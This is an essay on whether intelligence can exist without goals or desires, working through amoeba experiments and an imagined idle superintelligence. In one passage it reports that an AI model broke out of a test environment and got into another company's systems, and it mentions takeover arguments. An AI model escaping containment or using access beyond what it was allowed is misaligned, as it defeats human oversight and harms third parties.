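# Can intelligence exist without goals or desires? The amoeba and the idle superintelligence

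## The two cases and the question they raise

Intelligence and wanting usually come together. People solve problems mostly to get things they want, and dogs and crows seem to do the same on a smaller scale. Philosophers and AI researchers ask whether something could be intelligent without having goals or desires, and whether something could have goals but hardly any intelligence. *Separability* here means the view that each can exist without the other.

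Two cases show the view most plainly. The first is the amoeba, which seems to pursue things while understanding almost nothing. The second is an imagined machine that could solve almost any problem but does nothing until somebody asks it to.

### The amoeba

Richard Meadows used the amoeba this way in a 2025 essay, "Why I am No Longer an AI Doomer", on his blog Deep Dish. (A doomer is someone who expects advanced AI to destroy humanity.) He thought much of the argument about AI conflated several loose notions. When people ask why a pocket calculator does not seem intelligent, the usual answer is that it lacks agency. Humans solve problems in pursuit of their goals, while a calculator does nothing until someone presses a key. Meadows preferred to keep intelligence and agency separate. A calculator can do sums that few people could do in their heads, even though it has no agency. He considered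 an amoeba an agent, but "only a tiny bit smarter than a rock".

Meadows distinguishes the amoeba from the rock because the amoeba works against its own decay, though both eventually fall apart. The amoeba finds food by comparing the chemicals around it now with those it met earlier, and moving accordingly. It has no neurons; its internal scaffolding and chemistry do what a brain does in larger animals. Meadows counts this as agency, but he does not mean conscious choice, which would be a much bigger claim. Whether this is enough for having a goal is open to dispute.

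### The idle superintelligence

The idle superintelligence appears in Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, a 2026 essay by Jerry Kaplan, who took one of the first doctorates in artificial intelligence in 1979 and now teaches at Stanford. Kaplan was answering a call for an international treaty against *superintelligence*, meaning AI that far surpasses humans in every capacity. He objected, among other things, to the idea that such a system would develop its own goals. If someone built one, he wrote, there would be no reason to think it would do anything except "sit there waiting for some input from us". In *What Does AI Want?*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry quoted the line with approval and made a similar claim about existing systems. If nobody asks them anything, he wrote, they will "just sit there impassively until the end of time".

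Anyone can check Boudry's remark against an ordinary chatbot, which produces nothing between messages. Kaplan goes further and assumes that a far more capable machine would also stay idle, because its makers built it to wait. That is a fair reason to expect idleness from a machine of that design, but not necessarily from machines of other designs. Kaplan himself made a similar distinction when Lehmann (2026) interviewed him for *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan*. He compared chatbots to a dog that can bark but can't bite, and treated AI agents, programs that carry out chains of actions on someone's behalf, as a different case.

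The machine is idle only between requests. Once someone asks it for a proof or a vaccine, it goes to work, and that work is hard to describe without mentioning an aim. Kaplan accepts this much. He writes that AI systems carry out whatever goals people have set for them, and he cites a July 2026 incident in which an OpenAI model broke out of a test environment and got into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Kaplan was reassured that the model then finished its assigned task and reported back, but Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, point out that the incident proved much worse than the first announcements implied.

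The idle superintelligence is best understood as a mind with no goals *of its own*. It lacks self-initiated activity, meaning activity that starts from the system's own states rather than from an outside request or trigger. Whether the goals it takes from its users should disqualify it as an example of intelligence without goals depends partly on what a goal is.

### Four working definitions

- *Intelligence* is the ability to solve a broad range of problems.
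- A *goal* is an outcome that a system's behaviour is organised to bring about, adjusting when circumstances change.
- A *desire* is a state of mind that represents how things are to be and tends to move its owner to make them so.
- *Agency* is the capacity to act in pursuit of goals, as opposed to merely being moved or responding.

The definition of intelligence is Meadows's own. It is based on breadth, so a program that beats every human at chess but can do nothing else ranks low. Kaplan would resist this definition because he holds that intelligence is a subjective judgment, somewhat like beauty, and that it comes in many forms which may not be quantifiable. He may well be right that no single scale exists, but the definition requires only rough comparisons, and a person can solve more kinds of problem than an amoeba can. The definition doesn't settle the harder question of whether a mind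 that never uses its ability unprompted has the whole of intelligence or only part of it.

Boudry complains that the word "goal" covers two very different things. An evolved creature has non-negotiable drives that persist across situations and come with a sense of self and an urge to survive. A digital system has a narrow target that someone programmed into it, and no self. The definition above covers both, so saying that something has a goal doesn't imply that it has a self or an urge to survive.

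It is also much weaker than the notion common in AI theory. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk) gives *utility maximisation* as one well-defined concept of goal-directedness. A utility function is a rule that gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers, and a utility maximiser always does whatever makes that number as high as possible, given its beliefs. An amoeba might have a goal in the weak sense without coming close to maximising utility, and most people don't maximise utility either.

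A desire is a mental state, so if an amoeba has no mental states, it could have goals but no desires. People can also have a desire without a matching goal, because desires only tend to move people to act. For example, someone can want to learn Greek for thirty years without ever opening a grammar book.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* first defines an agent more broadly than the definition above, as any being that has the capacity to act. The standard philosophical account then ties action to intention and explains intention by the agent's mental states, which would seem to exclude the amoeba. But the same entry allows that beings incapable of intentional action may show genuine agency, which would include it. Meadows, replying to his readers in Deep Dish's *Highlights From the Comments on AI Doom*, suggested that an agent needs at least a standing reward signal, a persistent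 state from which to pursue its objectives, and some way of acting on the world to bring it closer to what the agent wants. He thought the language models of 2025 fell short because training had fixed their internal settings and each instance was short-lived. He admitted that his theory of agency was "more like a strong hunch than anything else".

### Why it takes two cases

Anyone who holds that intelligence and goals can each exist without the other has to deny both that everything with goals is intelligent and that everything intelligent has goals. A counterexample to one of these statements does not refute the other, just as a rich poet disproves "every poet is poor" but not "every poor person is a poet".

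The amoeba, if Meadows describes it correctly, is a counterexample to the idea that goals need much intelligence. Only the idle superintelligence bears on whether intelligence needs goals. Someone could agree that the amoeba has goals but deny that an idle superintelligence is possible, because striving came first in the history of life and thinking developed to serve it, so a thinker with nothing to strive for would have nothing to think about. Someone else could accept that the machine is possible but deny that the amoeba has goals, because having a goal requires some representation of the outcome, which the amoeba lacks.

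Crossing the two notions gives four combinations:

| | Has goals of its own | Has no goals of its own |
|---|---|---|
| Solves a broad range of problems | A person | The idle superintelligence |
| Solves few problems or none | An amoeba | A rock |

The person and the rock are uncontroversial. Meadows offers two real examples of intelligence without goals, the pocket calculator and ChatGPT as it was in 2025. The calculator is a weak example by his own definition, because it handles only one narrow kind of problem and so belongs closer to the rock. ChatGPT is a better example because it could already handle problems in many domains. But its place in the table depends on Meadows's further argument that a language model has nothing at stake, and the AI agents that companies build on such models are harder to place. Using the imagined machine avoids disputes about particular products, but it means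 relying on a hypothetical example.

The machine is also a more extreme case than the amoeba, because by stipulation it has no goals of its own, while the amoeba has a little intelligence. An amoeba is slightly smarter than a rock, since it solves the problem of finding food. It can therefore show that goals need very little intelligence, but not that they need none. The example gives no reason to reject the view that every goal requires at least some problem-solving.

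### Three strengths of the claim

People who say that intelligence and goals are separate may mean any of three things:

1. The conceptual claim: the two notions are distinct in meaning.
2. The possibility claim: a mind with one and not the other could exist.
3. The expectation claim: minds like that are what we should expect people to build.

Each goes beyond the one before it. Two ideas can differ in meaning even if they always occur together. Having three sides is a different idea from having three angles, but no polygon has one without the other. And many things could exist that nobody will build, such as a car that only turns left.

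These distinctions hardly matter for the amoeba. Amoebas exist, so if the description is right, something can have goals with very little intelligence. The distinctions matter a great deal for the machine, and Kaplan's sentence about it waiting for input is an expectation claim, the most demanding of the three.

One can consistently accept the conceptual claim and deny the expectation claim. Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) do this in *The Problem*, which sets out the position of MIRI, a research organisation that regards superintelligent AI as a threat to human survival. One of its key points is that artificial superintelligence is "very likely" to exhibit goal-oriented behaviour. That phrase would be odd if being intelligent simply meant having goals, because the claim would then be true by definition. So Bensinger and colleagues treat intelligence and goal-directedness as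 separate, and predict that the superintelligences people build will have both. They could agree with Kaplan on every definition and still disagree completely about what to expect.

Meadows separates intelligence from agency, but he also says that a true artificial general intelligence, one that can do anything humans can, will necessarily be an agent with desires of its own. He doubts that current methods will produce one. Boudry grants that natural selection in the wild could give machines autonomous drives after millions of rounds of reproduction. He denies only that we can assume superintelligence will come with them.

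Expectations can also change while the concepts stay the same. Meadows credits his interest in agency to a 2023 essay by Sarah Constantin, who doubted that machine learning was on track to acquire whatever makes human intelligence unique or lets an animal's intelligence keep it alive. In *Rethinking AI*, Constantin no longer stands by that essay as written and would now bet that the industry will eventually create minds in the full sense.

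AI researchers care about this question because many arguments that advanced AI is dangerous assume that a sufficiently capable system will want something. Idle Words' sceptical talk *Superintelligence* (2016) summed up the usual story as a hyperintelligent machine with "its own hypergoals", which it would achieve by manipulating people or using their bodies as raw material. If capable systems need not want anything, that story is missing a step. AI Impacts adds that even a system with goals might not fit the story, since the kind of goal-directedness that economic pressure favours may not imply a drive to control the universe.

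## What it takes to have a goal, tested on the amoeba

*Amoeba proteus* is a single-celled freshwater predator with no fixed shape. It moves by pushing out lobes called pseudopodia and flowing into them, and it eats by closing those lobes around smaller organisms. Whether this amounts to having a goal depends on what amoebae do and on what a goal is.

### Jennings's hunting amoebae

In 1906, the American zoologist Herbert Spencer Jennings described amoebae hunting. One of their common foods is the resting form of a microbe called *Euglena*, a smooth round cyst that rolls so easily that an amoeba tends to push it away on contact. In one case Jennings watched, the amoeba repeatedly followed the rolling cyst and pushed it on again. Sometimes it put out a pseudopodium on each side, as if to enclose the cyst, and sometimes it kept contact with the tip of a single long pseudopodium while the rest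 of its body caught up. The amoeba and the cyst moved in almost a full circle. After ten or fifteen minutes, another microbe swept the cyst away.

He also saw a stranger chase, which began after he tried to cut an amoeba in two with a fine glass rod and left its rear third trailing in a ball on a thread. A larger amoeba bumped into the ball, turned, followed it and swallowed it, and the thread snapped. The ball then began to move and crawled out. The larger amoeba caught it again, later lost it completely, reversed course and swallowed it once more. After lying still for about five minutes, the ball broke out through the larger amoeba's rear, and this time the larger amoeba did not go back.

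Jennings was convinced that if amoebae were big enough to meet in daily life, people would attribute hunger, desire, pleasure and pain to them on the same grounds as they do to dogs. He thought that doing so might even save someone's life if the amoeba were the size of a whale. He did not think this proved that amoebae are conscious, because he held that no observation could settle that question.

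The physiologist Jacques Loeb took the opposite view. *Reconsidering the evidence for learning in single cells* (Gershman, Balbi and colleagues, 2021) traces his idea to botany, where a tropism is a movement such as a plant turning its leaves until the light falls evenly on them. Loeb thought many movements of animals and microbes were forced in the same way, by light, chemicals, gravity or electricity acting unequally on different sides of the body. On his view, an amoeba following a cyst is also forced to move this way, rather than pursuing a goal.

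Some of Jennings's own observations favour Loeb. At one point the cyst rolled out of reach, and the amoeba kept going straight, which would have taken it away from its food. It turned only because a small pseudopodium on its left side happened to touch the cyst. We would expect this if contact with food simply draws out whichever part of the cell it touches. Jennings also saw two pseudopodia on opposite sides of one amoeba follow two different cysts, until only a narrow bridge joined the halves and one half dragged the other away.

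But Loeb's view doesn't easily explain how amoebae avoid things. When Jennings touched the front of an amoeba with a glass rod, it did not usually move directly away. The touched part contracted, and a new pseudopodium appeared somewhere else, most often along the same front edge. If the new direction led to another touch, the amoeba changed direction again. The touch stopped the cell, but the cell's own condition, including which end was already in front, helped determine where it went next. Jennings compared this to trial and error in higher animals. He also noted that an amoeba floating free in the water, with nothing acting on one side more than another, stretches long arms in all directions until one meets a surface.

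### Whether amoebae learn

Loeb's best case for forced movement is the amoeba's response to electricity. When a current runs through the water, amoebae creep towards the negative electrode, the cathode. They probably never meet such currents in nature, and Jennings found that a very strong one bursts the cell open.

De la Fuente, Bringas and colleagues (2019), in *Evidence of conditioned behavior in amoebae*, tried to reverse this movement by training, much as Ivan Pavlov trained dogs to salivate at a sound that had come with food. When they put 50 amoebae in an electric field, all of them moved towards the cathode. They exposed another 50 to nFMLP, a small molecule that can be a sign of food because bacteria give it off, and 86% moved towards it. Then they combined the two, placing the nFMLP at the positive electrode, the anode. Of 180 cells exposed to both for half an hour, 53% went to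 the anode.

The researchers took cells that had gone to the anode, rested them for five minutes and put 85 of them in a clean chamber with the electric field but no nFMLP. Of these, 82% moved towards the anode, which no untrained cell had done. To check that the cells were not just heading for the same place, the researchers swapped the electrodes. Of 50 cells, 58% still went to the anode, now at the opposite end. In another group, which rested for half an hour before the swap, 14 of 25 did so. The effect was temporary, lasting 44 minutes on average among cells that lost it during the tests.

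Exposure to nFMLP alone did not produce the change, since 50 cells exposed to it without the field later moved to the cathode as usual. Even so, De la Fuente and colleagues did not claim Pavlovian conditioning in the strict sense, because they had not run all the controls this requires. They also allowed that nFMLP might have switched some cells' response to the field even if the cells had not linked the anode to food.

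Much the same group followed this up with more than 2,000 cells from three species in *Associative Conditioning Is a Robust Systemic Behavior in Unicellular Organisms* (Carrasco-Pujante, Bringas and colleagues, 2021). They found that 78% of 217 trained cells went to the anode. As a control, they put the nFMLP at the cathode for 55 other cells. When those cells were later exposed to the field alone, 98% went to the cathode, so exposure to nFMLP and the field together is not enough to reverse the response. They concluded that the trained cells must have linked the anode with nFMLP. However, none of the 55 control cells had clearly moved towards the anode during the control procedure. Half an hour of moving that way might be enough to switch a cell's response, regardless of what is at the anode.

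Carrasco-Pujante and colleagues also reported that some populations of cells went to the anode without training, and advised other researchers to test for this beforehand. The precaution matters because the experiment works by picking out cells that go to the anode.

The nearest independent work tests a different question: whether amoebae can anticipate a regular event. In *Anticipation of periodic events influences cell motility in amoeba proteus* (2026), Mueller, Martin and colleagues gave each of 21 amoebae four evenly spaced pulses of blue light, which slows the streaming of fluid inside the cell, and then left the cells in the dark. When the next pulse would have come, the median streaming speed fell by about 30%, and 19 of the 21 cells slowed by more than a fifth. Only five cells had slowed that much in one comparison period before the first pulse, and seven in another. At the second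 and third missing pulses, the group as a whole no longer slowed significantly. The researchers could not measure the films blind, so their expectations may have influenced the result.

Biologists have long argued over claims like these. In the 1950s the psychologist Beatrice Gelber repeatedly dipped a wire coated with bacteria into cultures of *Paramecium*, another single-celled organism, and found that the cells later gathered on a clean wire. Critics replied that bacteria left in the liquid could explain this behaviour. Gershman and colleagues think Gelber was right, but Judith Van Houten, an expert on *Paramecium*, considers the experiments flawed, according to The Scientist. Gershman and colleagues also point out that a failed attempt to repeat Jennings's work on the trumpet-shaped microbe *Stentor* used the wrong species, and that later experiments with the right one supported him.

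The dispute about learning matters more for how intelligent amoebae are than for whether they have goals. Jennings's amoeba could have been trying to catch the cyst even if it learned nothing. Whether it was trying depends on what a goal is.

### Three accounts of a goal

It also helps to test each account on a thermostat and a rock. Most people are unsure whether a thermostat has a goal, but nearly everyone agrees that a rock doesn't, so an account that implies a rock has a goal is wrong.

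In 1943 the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow explained purpose in terms of negative feedback. They held that a system has a purpose if the gap between its present state and some end state controls what it does next. A thermostat qualifies, unlike a rock, because it turns the heating on when the room is too cold and off when the gap closes. They put the amoeba in a simple class of purposeful systems. A cat runs to where the mouse is going to be, but an amoeba follows a moving target with no sign that it predicts the target's path. That fits the behavior of the amoeba that went straight on when its cyst rolled left.

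Feedback needs a signal from the goal, but animals often pursue things that aren't there. The philosopher Israel Scheffler gave the example of a cat crouching at an empty mousehole. The trained amoebae raise the same problem if they were after food, since there was no food signal at the anode. If they were steering by the electric field instead, their goal was the anode and not food.

The philosopher Ernest Nagel developed the feedback idea into a more general account. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, summarises Nagel's two main conditions. The system must be able to reach the same end from different starting points and by different routes (plasticity), and it must adjust internally to stay on course when something disturbs it (persistence). Nagel's example was how the human body keeps the water content of the blood at about 90%. The amoeba meets both conditions. It followed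 the cyst around most of a circle, sometimes using two pseudopodia and sometimes one. A thermostat can start from any temperature and cope with an open window, but it has only one way of warming the room.

A marble in a bowl seems to meet these conditions too. It comes to rest at the bottom wherever on the side it is released, even if it is nudged on the way down. Nagel didn't want to say that marbles have goals, so he added a further condition, which Okasha calls somewhat obscure. Roughly, whatever makes the correction must be able to vary independently of what it corrects. The force that brings the marble back depends directly on where the marble is, whereas a boiler could be on or off at any room temperature, and only the thermostat's wiring makes it respond to the temperature.

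Electricity is a harder case for Nagel. An untrained amoeba heads for the cathode whichever way it was facing, and keeps going. By Nagel's conditions, reaching the cathode looks like one of its goals, although the amoeba doesn't benefit from getting there.

Ruth Millikan's 1984 theory of function avoids this result. On her view, a trait's function is whatever earlier versions of it did that helped them spread. The heart's function is to pump blood because pumping blood helped earlier animals with hearts survive and reproduce. If a goal is a function of this kind, the goal of following cysts is food, because amoebae that caught food left descendants. Moving to the cathode has no goal unless it once helped amoebae in some way nobody has noticed. The theory also covers the empty mousehole, since a behaviour's function depends on past successes and not on what is there now. A thermostat has a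 function only because people designed it for a purpose, and a rock has none unless someone uses it as a doorstop.

However, functions and goals can differ. Okasha points out that a stag's antlers are for something, but it makes no sense to ask what their goal is. He also discusses the philosopher Larry Wright's example of plankton that move up and down in the water during the day. Experiments with lamps can show that their movement follows the light, so Wright took their goal to be a steady level of light. But the movement evolved because of some benefit that goes along with the light. Wright thought the benefit was a steady supply of oxygen, while Okasha thinks it is more likely to be avoiding predators. Similarly, an amoeba's goal might be to move towards nFMLP, even though the function of that movement is to get food.

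Millikan's approach also makes goals depend entirely on history. If lightning struck a swamp and by chance produced an exact copy of an amoeba, the copy would chase cysts as well as any other amoeba. But on this account its chasing would have no goal, which is hard to believe.

### Dennett's lectern

Daniel Dennett proposed a different test, based on whether treating something as if it had goals helps to predict its behaviour. An observer who takes what he called the *intentional stance* assumes that the thing is rational, works out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predicts that it will do whatever best serves those wants. Dennett held that if these predictions are reliable and detailed, the thing really does have beliefs and desires. Its goals are the outcomes that the observer has to treat it as wanting in order to predict correctly.

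An obvious objection is that this gives goals to everything. Dennett raised it himself, using the example of a lectern in a lecture hall. Suppose the lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. A rational agent with that belief and desire would stay put, as the lectern does, so the intentional stance correctly predicts the lectern's behaviour.

Dennett answered that the prediction is worthless because everyone already knew the lectern would stay where it was. Attributing beliefs and desires is useful only when it helps predict something that a simpler description would miss. Another test is to push the lectern into the corridor. An agent that wanted to be at the centre of the civilised world would go back, but the lectern stays in the corridor. Saying that it wants to be wherever it happens to be would predict nothing, because that desire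 fits anything it does.

A thermostat is a borderline case. Assuming that it wants the room at 20 degrees lets us predict when the heating will come on, but so does knowing what a thermostat is for. Dennett was willing to count thermostats as the simplest systems with beliefs and desires, and thought no sharp line separated them from systems with richer ones.

Jennings had used much the same test in 1906. He remarked that people do not credit a stone with consciousness, because that would not help them understand or control it, but they do credit a dog with consciousness, because that helps them foresee what it will do. He found that thinking of amoebae as conscious helped him predict what they did under the microscope. If Loeb was right, a few simple rules about how each part of the cell reacts to contact and chemicals would predict the amoeba's behavior just as well, and the amoeba would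 be more like the lectern. Those rules work well for parts of the cyst chase. They work less well for the larger amoeba that turned back for its escaped prey, a chase that Jennings doubted anyone could break down into simple reactions.

People also tend to see goals where there are none. In *Intentions and Goals*, Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, noted that people say a puzzle piece "doesn't want to fit in". He suggested that they talk this way because the object resists them, much as a strong urge does. The puzzle piece fails Dennett's test because its shape already explains why it won't fit.

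Here is how the four accounts come out:

| | Amoeba | Thermostat | Rock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback control | Has goals, but follows without predicting | Has a goal | No goal |
| Persistence and flexibility | Has goals, perhaps including reaching the cathode | Has a goal, with one way of reaching it | No goal |
| Function fixed by natural selection | Has goals such as getting food | Has only the purpose its designers gave it | No goal |
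| Intentional stance | Has goals, if they predict more than simple rules do | Borderline | No goal |

### Whether a goal needs a representation

The amoeba can have goals under all four accounts. Anyone who disagrees will probably argue that a goal requires some representation of the outcome. Minsky's own account includes this requirement, since he wrote that a process has a goal if it starts from a description of a future situation, has methods for reducing the difference between it and the present one, and keeps applying them. Amoebae have several methods and keep applying them, but it is much less clear that anything inside the cell describes a captured cyst.

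But Minsky accepted very simple descriptions. He allowed that a description could consist of a single property, and he counted the system that keeps a baby's temperature normal. If that system contains a description of the right temperature, an amoeba's chemistry could presumably contain an equally crude description of food. Requiring more detail would also exclude many of the bodily processes that biologists describe as goal-directed. The biologist Ernst Mayr, whose views Okasha compares with Nagel's, dealt with this by dividing goal-directed processes into two categories. "Purposive" behaviour requires a mental representation of the goal, while "teleonomic" processes require only an evolved program that guides them towards an endpoint, as when a bacterium moves to where there is more oxygen.

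Tyler Burge defended a similar distinction in his 2009 paper "Primitive Agency and Natural Norms", arguing that agency does not require representation and exists in organisms too simple to perceive anything. One of his examples was the paramecium, a single cell that swims by beating the tiny hairs on its surface in a coordinated way. Burge counted this swimming as agency because the whole organism does it and it serves the organism's needs. Digestion serves those needs too, but it happens inside the organism. He did not say that paramecia have beliefs or desires.

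An amoeba flowing around a cyst seems to meet the same standard. The amoeba whose two halves went after different cysts is a harder case, because for a while each half seemed to be pursuing something but the amoeba as a whole was not.

The working definition of a goal in Section 1 does not require representation, so the amoeba can have goals whether or not it represents them. Desire does require representation, because it is by definition a state of mind.

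### How much intelligence the amoeba needs

Catching a cyst requires some ability to solve problems, because the cyst rolls away and the amoeba has to change what it is doing to keep up. On the working definition, having any goal requires some of this ability, since behaviour that never adjusted to circumstances would not count as pursuing a goal.

Millikan's account comes closest to allowing that. Most sperm never reach an egg, yet reaching one is their function, so something can have a function that it is very bad at performing. But some of its predecessors must have performed it.

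The problem-solving can be extremely narrow, though. A thermostat solves one problem in one way. The working definition of intelligence depends on breadth, so if a thermostat has a goal, having a goal takes almost no intelligence. An amoeba can do more than a thermostat, including finding food, getting around obstacles, moving away from heat and harmful chemicals, and getting back onto a surface when it is floating. That is still a short list, and much of its success comes from changing direction until something works.

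Jennings instead thought of intelligence as the ability to improve one's behaviour in response to experience, and he believed that single cells show the beginnings of it. If the conditioning experiments hold up, amoebae have a little of this kind of intelligence, though its effects seem to last only about an hour. That would make them somewhat smarter than Meadows suggested when he called the amoeba only a tiny bit smarter than a rock. But their goals would not depend on this intelligence, since an amoeba that never learned anything could still follow a rolling cyst for 15 minutes.

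## How a desire differs from a goal

A goal shows in what something does, but a desire is a state of mind. Telling whether an amoeba or an idle machine wants anything therefore requires knowing what makes a state of mind a desire, as well as watching how the amoeba or machine behaves.

### Anscombe's shopping list

In 1957 the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe described two uses of a grocery list, an example that Millikan (1995) retells in *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*. Suppose the list includes butter, but the bag contains margarine. If the list is for shopping, the shopper has made a mistake and should go back for butter. If it is a record of what the shopper bought, the list is wrong, and the shopper should cross out "butter".

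Philosophers say that beliefs and desires differ in *direction of fit*. A belief is supposed to match the world, while a desire is satisfied when the world matches it. A person who believes it is sunny and steps out into the rain has a false belief and ought to change it. A person who wants sun and gets rain has not made a mistake, and the desire would be satisfied only if the weather changed.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) reports no agreement on what this comparison literally means. It may mean that beliefs ought to match the world while the world ought to match desires, or that the world tends to cause true beliefs while desires tend to cause changes in the world that satisfy them. On either reading, direction of fit does not seem to be enough to make something a desire. When a thermostat's dial is at 20 degrees and the room is at 17, the way to fix the mismatch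 is to heat the room, not turn the dial. The dial works like the shopping list, but few people would call it a state of mind.

### Acting, learning and feeling

Someone who wants tea will usually put the kettle on, enjoy the tea, and later repeat whatever they did to get it. The three faces in the title of Schroeder's *Three Faces of Desire* (2004) are motivation, pleasure and reward. Theories of desire differ mainly over which of these is essential and which are only normal effects.

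Most philosophers explain desire in terms of action. In the simplest version of this theory, to desire something is to have a disposition to act so as to bring it about. A disposition is a tendency that shows only in the right conditions, as sugar's tendency to dissolve doesn't show while it is dry. A person who craves a mango but can't face going to the shop still has the disposition. The problem with this theory is that a woman who stutters has a disposition to act so as to stutter, though she may not want to.

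Michael Smith, who follows David Hume in holding that belief alone never moves anyone to act, defends a stricter version. An organism desires an outcome if it is disposed to do whatever it *believes* is likely to bring that outcome about. This deals with the stutter, but not with Dennis Stampe's case of a nervous tennis player who believes that serving in a certain way will cause a double fault, and whose belief itself makes them serve that way. The player has the disposition but doesn't want the double fault.

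The amoeba has desires on the simple version, perhaps including a desire to reach the cathode. On Smith's version, it has desires only if it has beliefs about which actions lead to food, and nothing in the hunts that Jennings watched requires such beliefs. An AI agent comes close to meeting Smith's definition if it keeps a model of its situation, predicts what each possible action would lead to and picks the one most likely to complete its task, though it is unclear whether its model amounts to a set of beliefs.

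Schroeder thinks action is only an effect of desire. On his theory, an organism desires something if it uses representations of that thing to drive reward-based learning, the unconscious process that strengthens whatever has led to reward. He bases this on neuroscience, arguing that one brain structure, the reward system that releases dopamine, causes the actions, the pleasure and some of the shifts of attention that go with wanting, and that its role is to drive learning. Carolyn Morillo studied the same system and concluded that its activity is itself pleasure. The evidence seems to favour Schroeder, since rats deprived of their reward systems can still enjoy tastes.

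Schroeder's theory implies that a creature could desire sunny days without enjoying them, minding cloudy ones or feeling any urge to do something about the weather. Many philosophers find that hard to accept. He can answer that people once knew water only by its look and taste, and had to learn from science what it was.

The trained amoebae in Section 2 probably don't qualify. If the experiments hold up, they show that one stimulus can change a cell's response to another, but not that a representation of food drove the change. For AI, the answer depends on how the system is trained. Developers train many systems by reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a high score. But a separate program often calculates the score, so the system may learn without itself representing what it is learning to get. This learning also stops if the developers then freeze the system's internal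 settings. Schroeder's theory might therefore imply that a system had desires in training and lost them on release, which would be odd if it went on pursuing the same things in the same way.

A third group of philosophers holds that desiring something means being attracted to it. For Galen Strawson, wanting something to be true is being disposed to feel pleasure when it seems true and displeasure when it seems false. Stampe and Graham Oddie hold instead that the thing must appear good to you, somewhat as a face appears familiar. This is different from judging it good, since a person can be quite sure that going to the dentist is a good idea without its appearing good at all.

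These theories fit the experience of craving better than they fit some other desires. Roughley points out in *Wanting and Affect* that people want their children to do well even after they themselves have died and will feel nothing about it. Rats seem to want to get away from cats, but it is doubtful that rats represent anything as good, which is a problem for theories that explain desire as an appearance of goodness.

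An amoeba is a more doubtful case than a rat. Jennings thought no observation could show whether amoebae are conscious, and without some kind of experience an amoeba could not feel attracted to anything. The same difficulty arises with AI systems, but it is more confusing because a language model can describe a craving convincingly. The model was trained on writing by people who had cravings, so its description is poor evidence that it feels one.

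### States that both report and command

All three theories treat desires as separate from beliefs. Millikan argues that the simplest minds have states that serve as both. She named them *pushmi-pullyu* representations, after the two-headed animal in the Doctor Dolittle books.

Millikan's main example is the call a hen makes when she finds food. The call works as a command, because its function is to bring the chicks to the food, and as a report, because it can do this only if there is food where the hen is calling. Millikan thinks the call leads straight to the chick's movement, without the chick first forming the belief that there is food over there, consulting its desire to eat and concluding that it should go. Similarly, a honey bee's dance shows other bees both where the nectar is and where to fly.

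A pushmi-pullyu state is not just a belief and a desire joined together. Beliefs and desires are useless to an animal until they are combined, so an animal that has them separately also needs a way to draw practical conclusions from the two. An animal with only pushmi-pullyu states does not need this. Millikan thinks that storing information with no immediate use, or representing a goal without yet knowing how to reach it, is a more advanced ability.

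People may have kept some of these states. A parent who tells a child "we don't eat peas with our fingers" is both describing how people eat and telling the child to eat that way. Millikan suspects that human intentions work this way. Someone who intends to leave at six has decided what to do, and can also treat leaving at six as a fact when planning dinner.

Artiga, in *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, objects that combining this idea with Millikan's general theory of representation makes every representation pushmi-pullyu, including ordinary beliefs, which would defeat the purpose of the distinction. But the problem may lie in Millikan's general theory. Whatever gives a hen's call its content, a chick that can only run towards food still differs from a person who can know where the food is and stay put.

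An amoeba is, if anything, simpler than the chick. When it meets a chemical from bacteria, the same change inside the cell both registers the chemical and helps steer the cell towards it. If this change represents anything, it is probably a pushmi-pullyu representation, and the amoeba has no desires separate from its beliefs. It can still be an example of something with goals and very little intelligence. But it has no state that is only knowledge or only wanting, so the question of whether knowledge could exist without wants arises only for more complex minds.

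### Why some animals separated the two

In his 2003 book *Thought in a Hostile World*, Kim Sterelny tried to explain how such minds evolved. Responding to a single cue in a single way works as long as the cue is reliable, but predators, prey and rivals often benefit from making it unreliable. Male fireflies, for instance, fly towards the flashes of females of their own species, but females of some other species imitate those flashes and eat the males that arrive. An animal that checks several cues is harder to fool. If it can also store information without tying it to one response, it can use that information to feed, hide or flee. Sterelny argued that pressures like these produced states resembling beliefs.

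Sterelny did not think the argument extended to desires. The parts of one body gain nothing by deceiving each other, so an animal can usually rely on a simple signal such as thirst to tell when it needs water. An animal could therefore have quite rich information about the world and only a handful of drives. On his account, preferences, which rank possible outcomes, became worth having as animals became able to do more things, because a few competing drives are a poor way to choose among many options.

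He may have exaggerated the difference. Thirst can be vague, and even clear hunger doesn't show whether a particular fig is worth climbing for, since that depends on how ripe it is, how high it is and what else there is to eat. An animal that already kept track of figs would probably do better if it also kept track of what they were worth.

In *The Priority of Preferences in the Evolution of Minds*, Spurrett argues that information about the world isn't worth the resources it takes up unless something in the animal uses it to decide what to do first. He writes that nobody seriously expects evolved minds to be "disinterested epistemologists", meaning creatures that collect knowledge for no purpose. His argument makes it unlikely that evolution ever produced such a creature, but it doesn't rule out building one, since engineers can maintain a machine whether or not it uses what it knows.

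### The Weather Watchers

The best-known example of desire without action is the Weather Watchers in Strawson's 1994 book *Mental Reality*, in a passage that Atheist Ethicist's *On Desire 2018. Part 19* (2018) reproduces. They are intelligent creatures, rooted to the surface of a planet, who take a deep interest in the local weather. They have sensations, thoughts, emotions, beliefs and desires, and they understand that they live in a world of objects in space. But they can't act. Their bodies have no parts for it, and nothing in their minds has any observable effect. One of them might hope all night for sun, rejoice at a clear dawn and feel disappointed when the clouds come over.

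Strawson stipulates that the Weather Watchers "are not even disposed to behave in any way". This distinguishes them from paralysed people. Milligan (2007) notes in *Whimsical Desires* that a paralysed person still has dispositions to act, which is partly why paralysis is so frustrating. If Weather Watchers are possible and really do hope for sun, desire can't be a disposition to act.

One response is to deny that Weather Watchers have desires. Sabine Döring and Bahadir Eker argued in 2017 that people cannot desire something while thinking that nothing they could do would help them get it. On this view, a Weather Watcher's hope for sun is at most a wish.

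But people often seem to want things they can't affect. Milligan describes a man whose best friend has written a paper arguing that a strange substance on a distant planet is water. The man wants his friend to be right, so he wants the substance to be water. He knows he can't make it so, and he may not even be frustrated. It seems arbitrary to say that he doesn't really want it.

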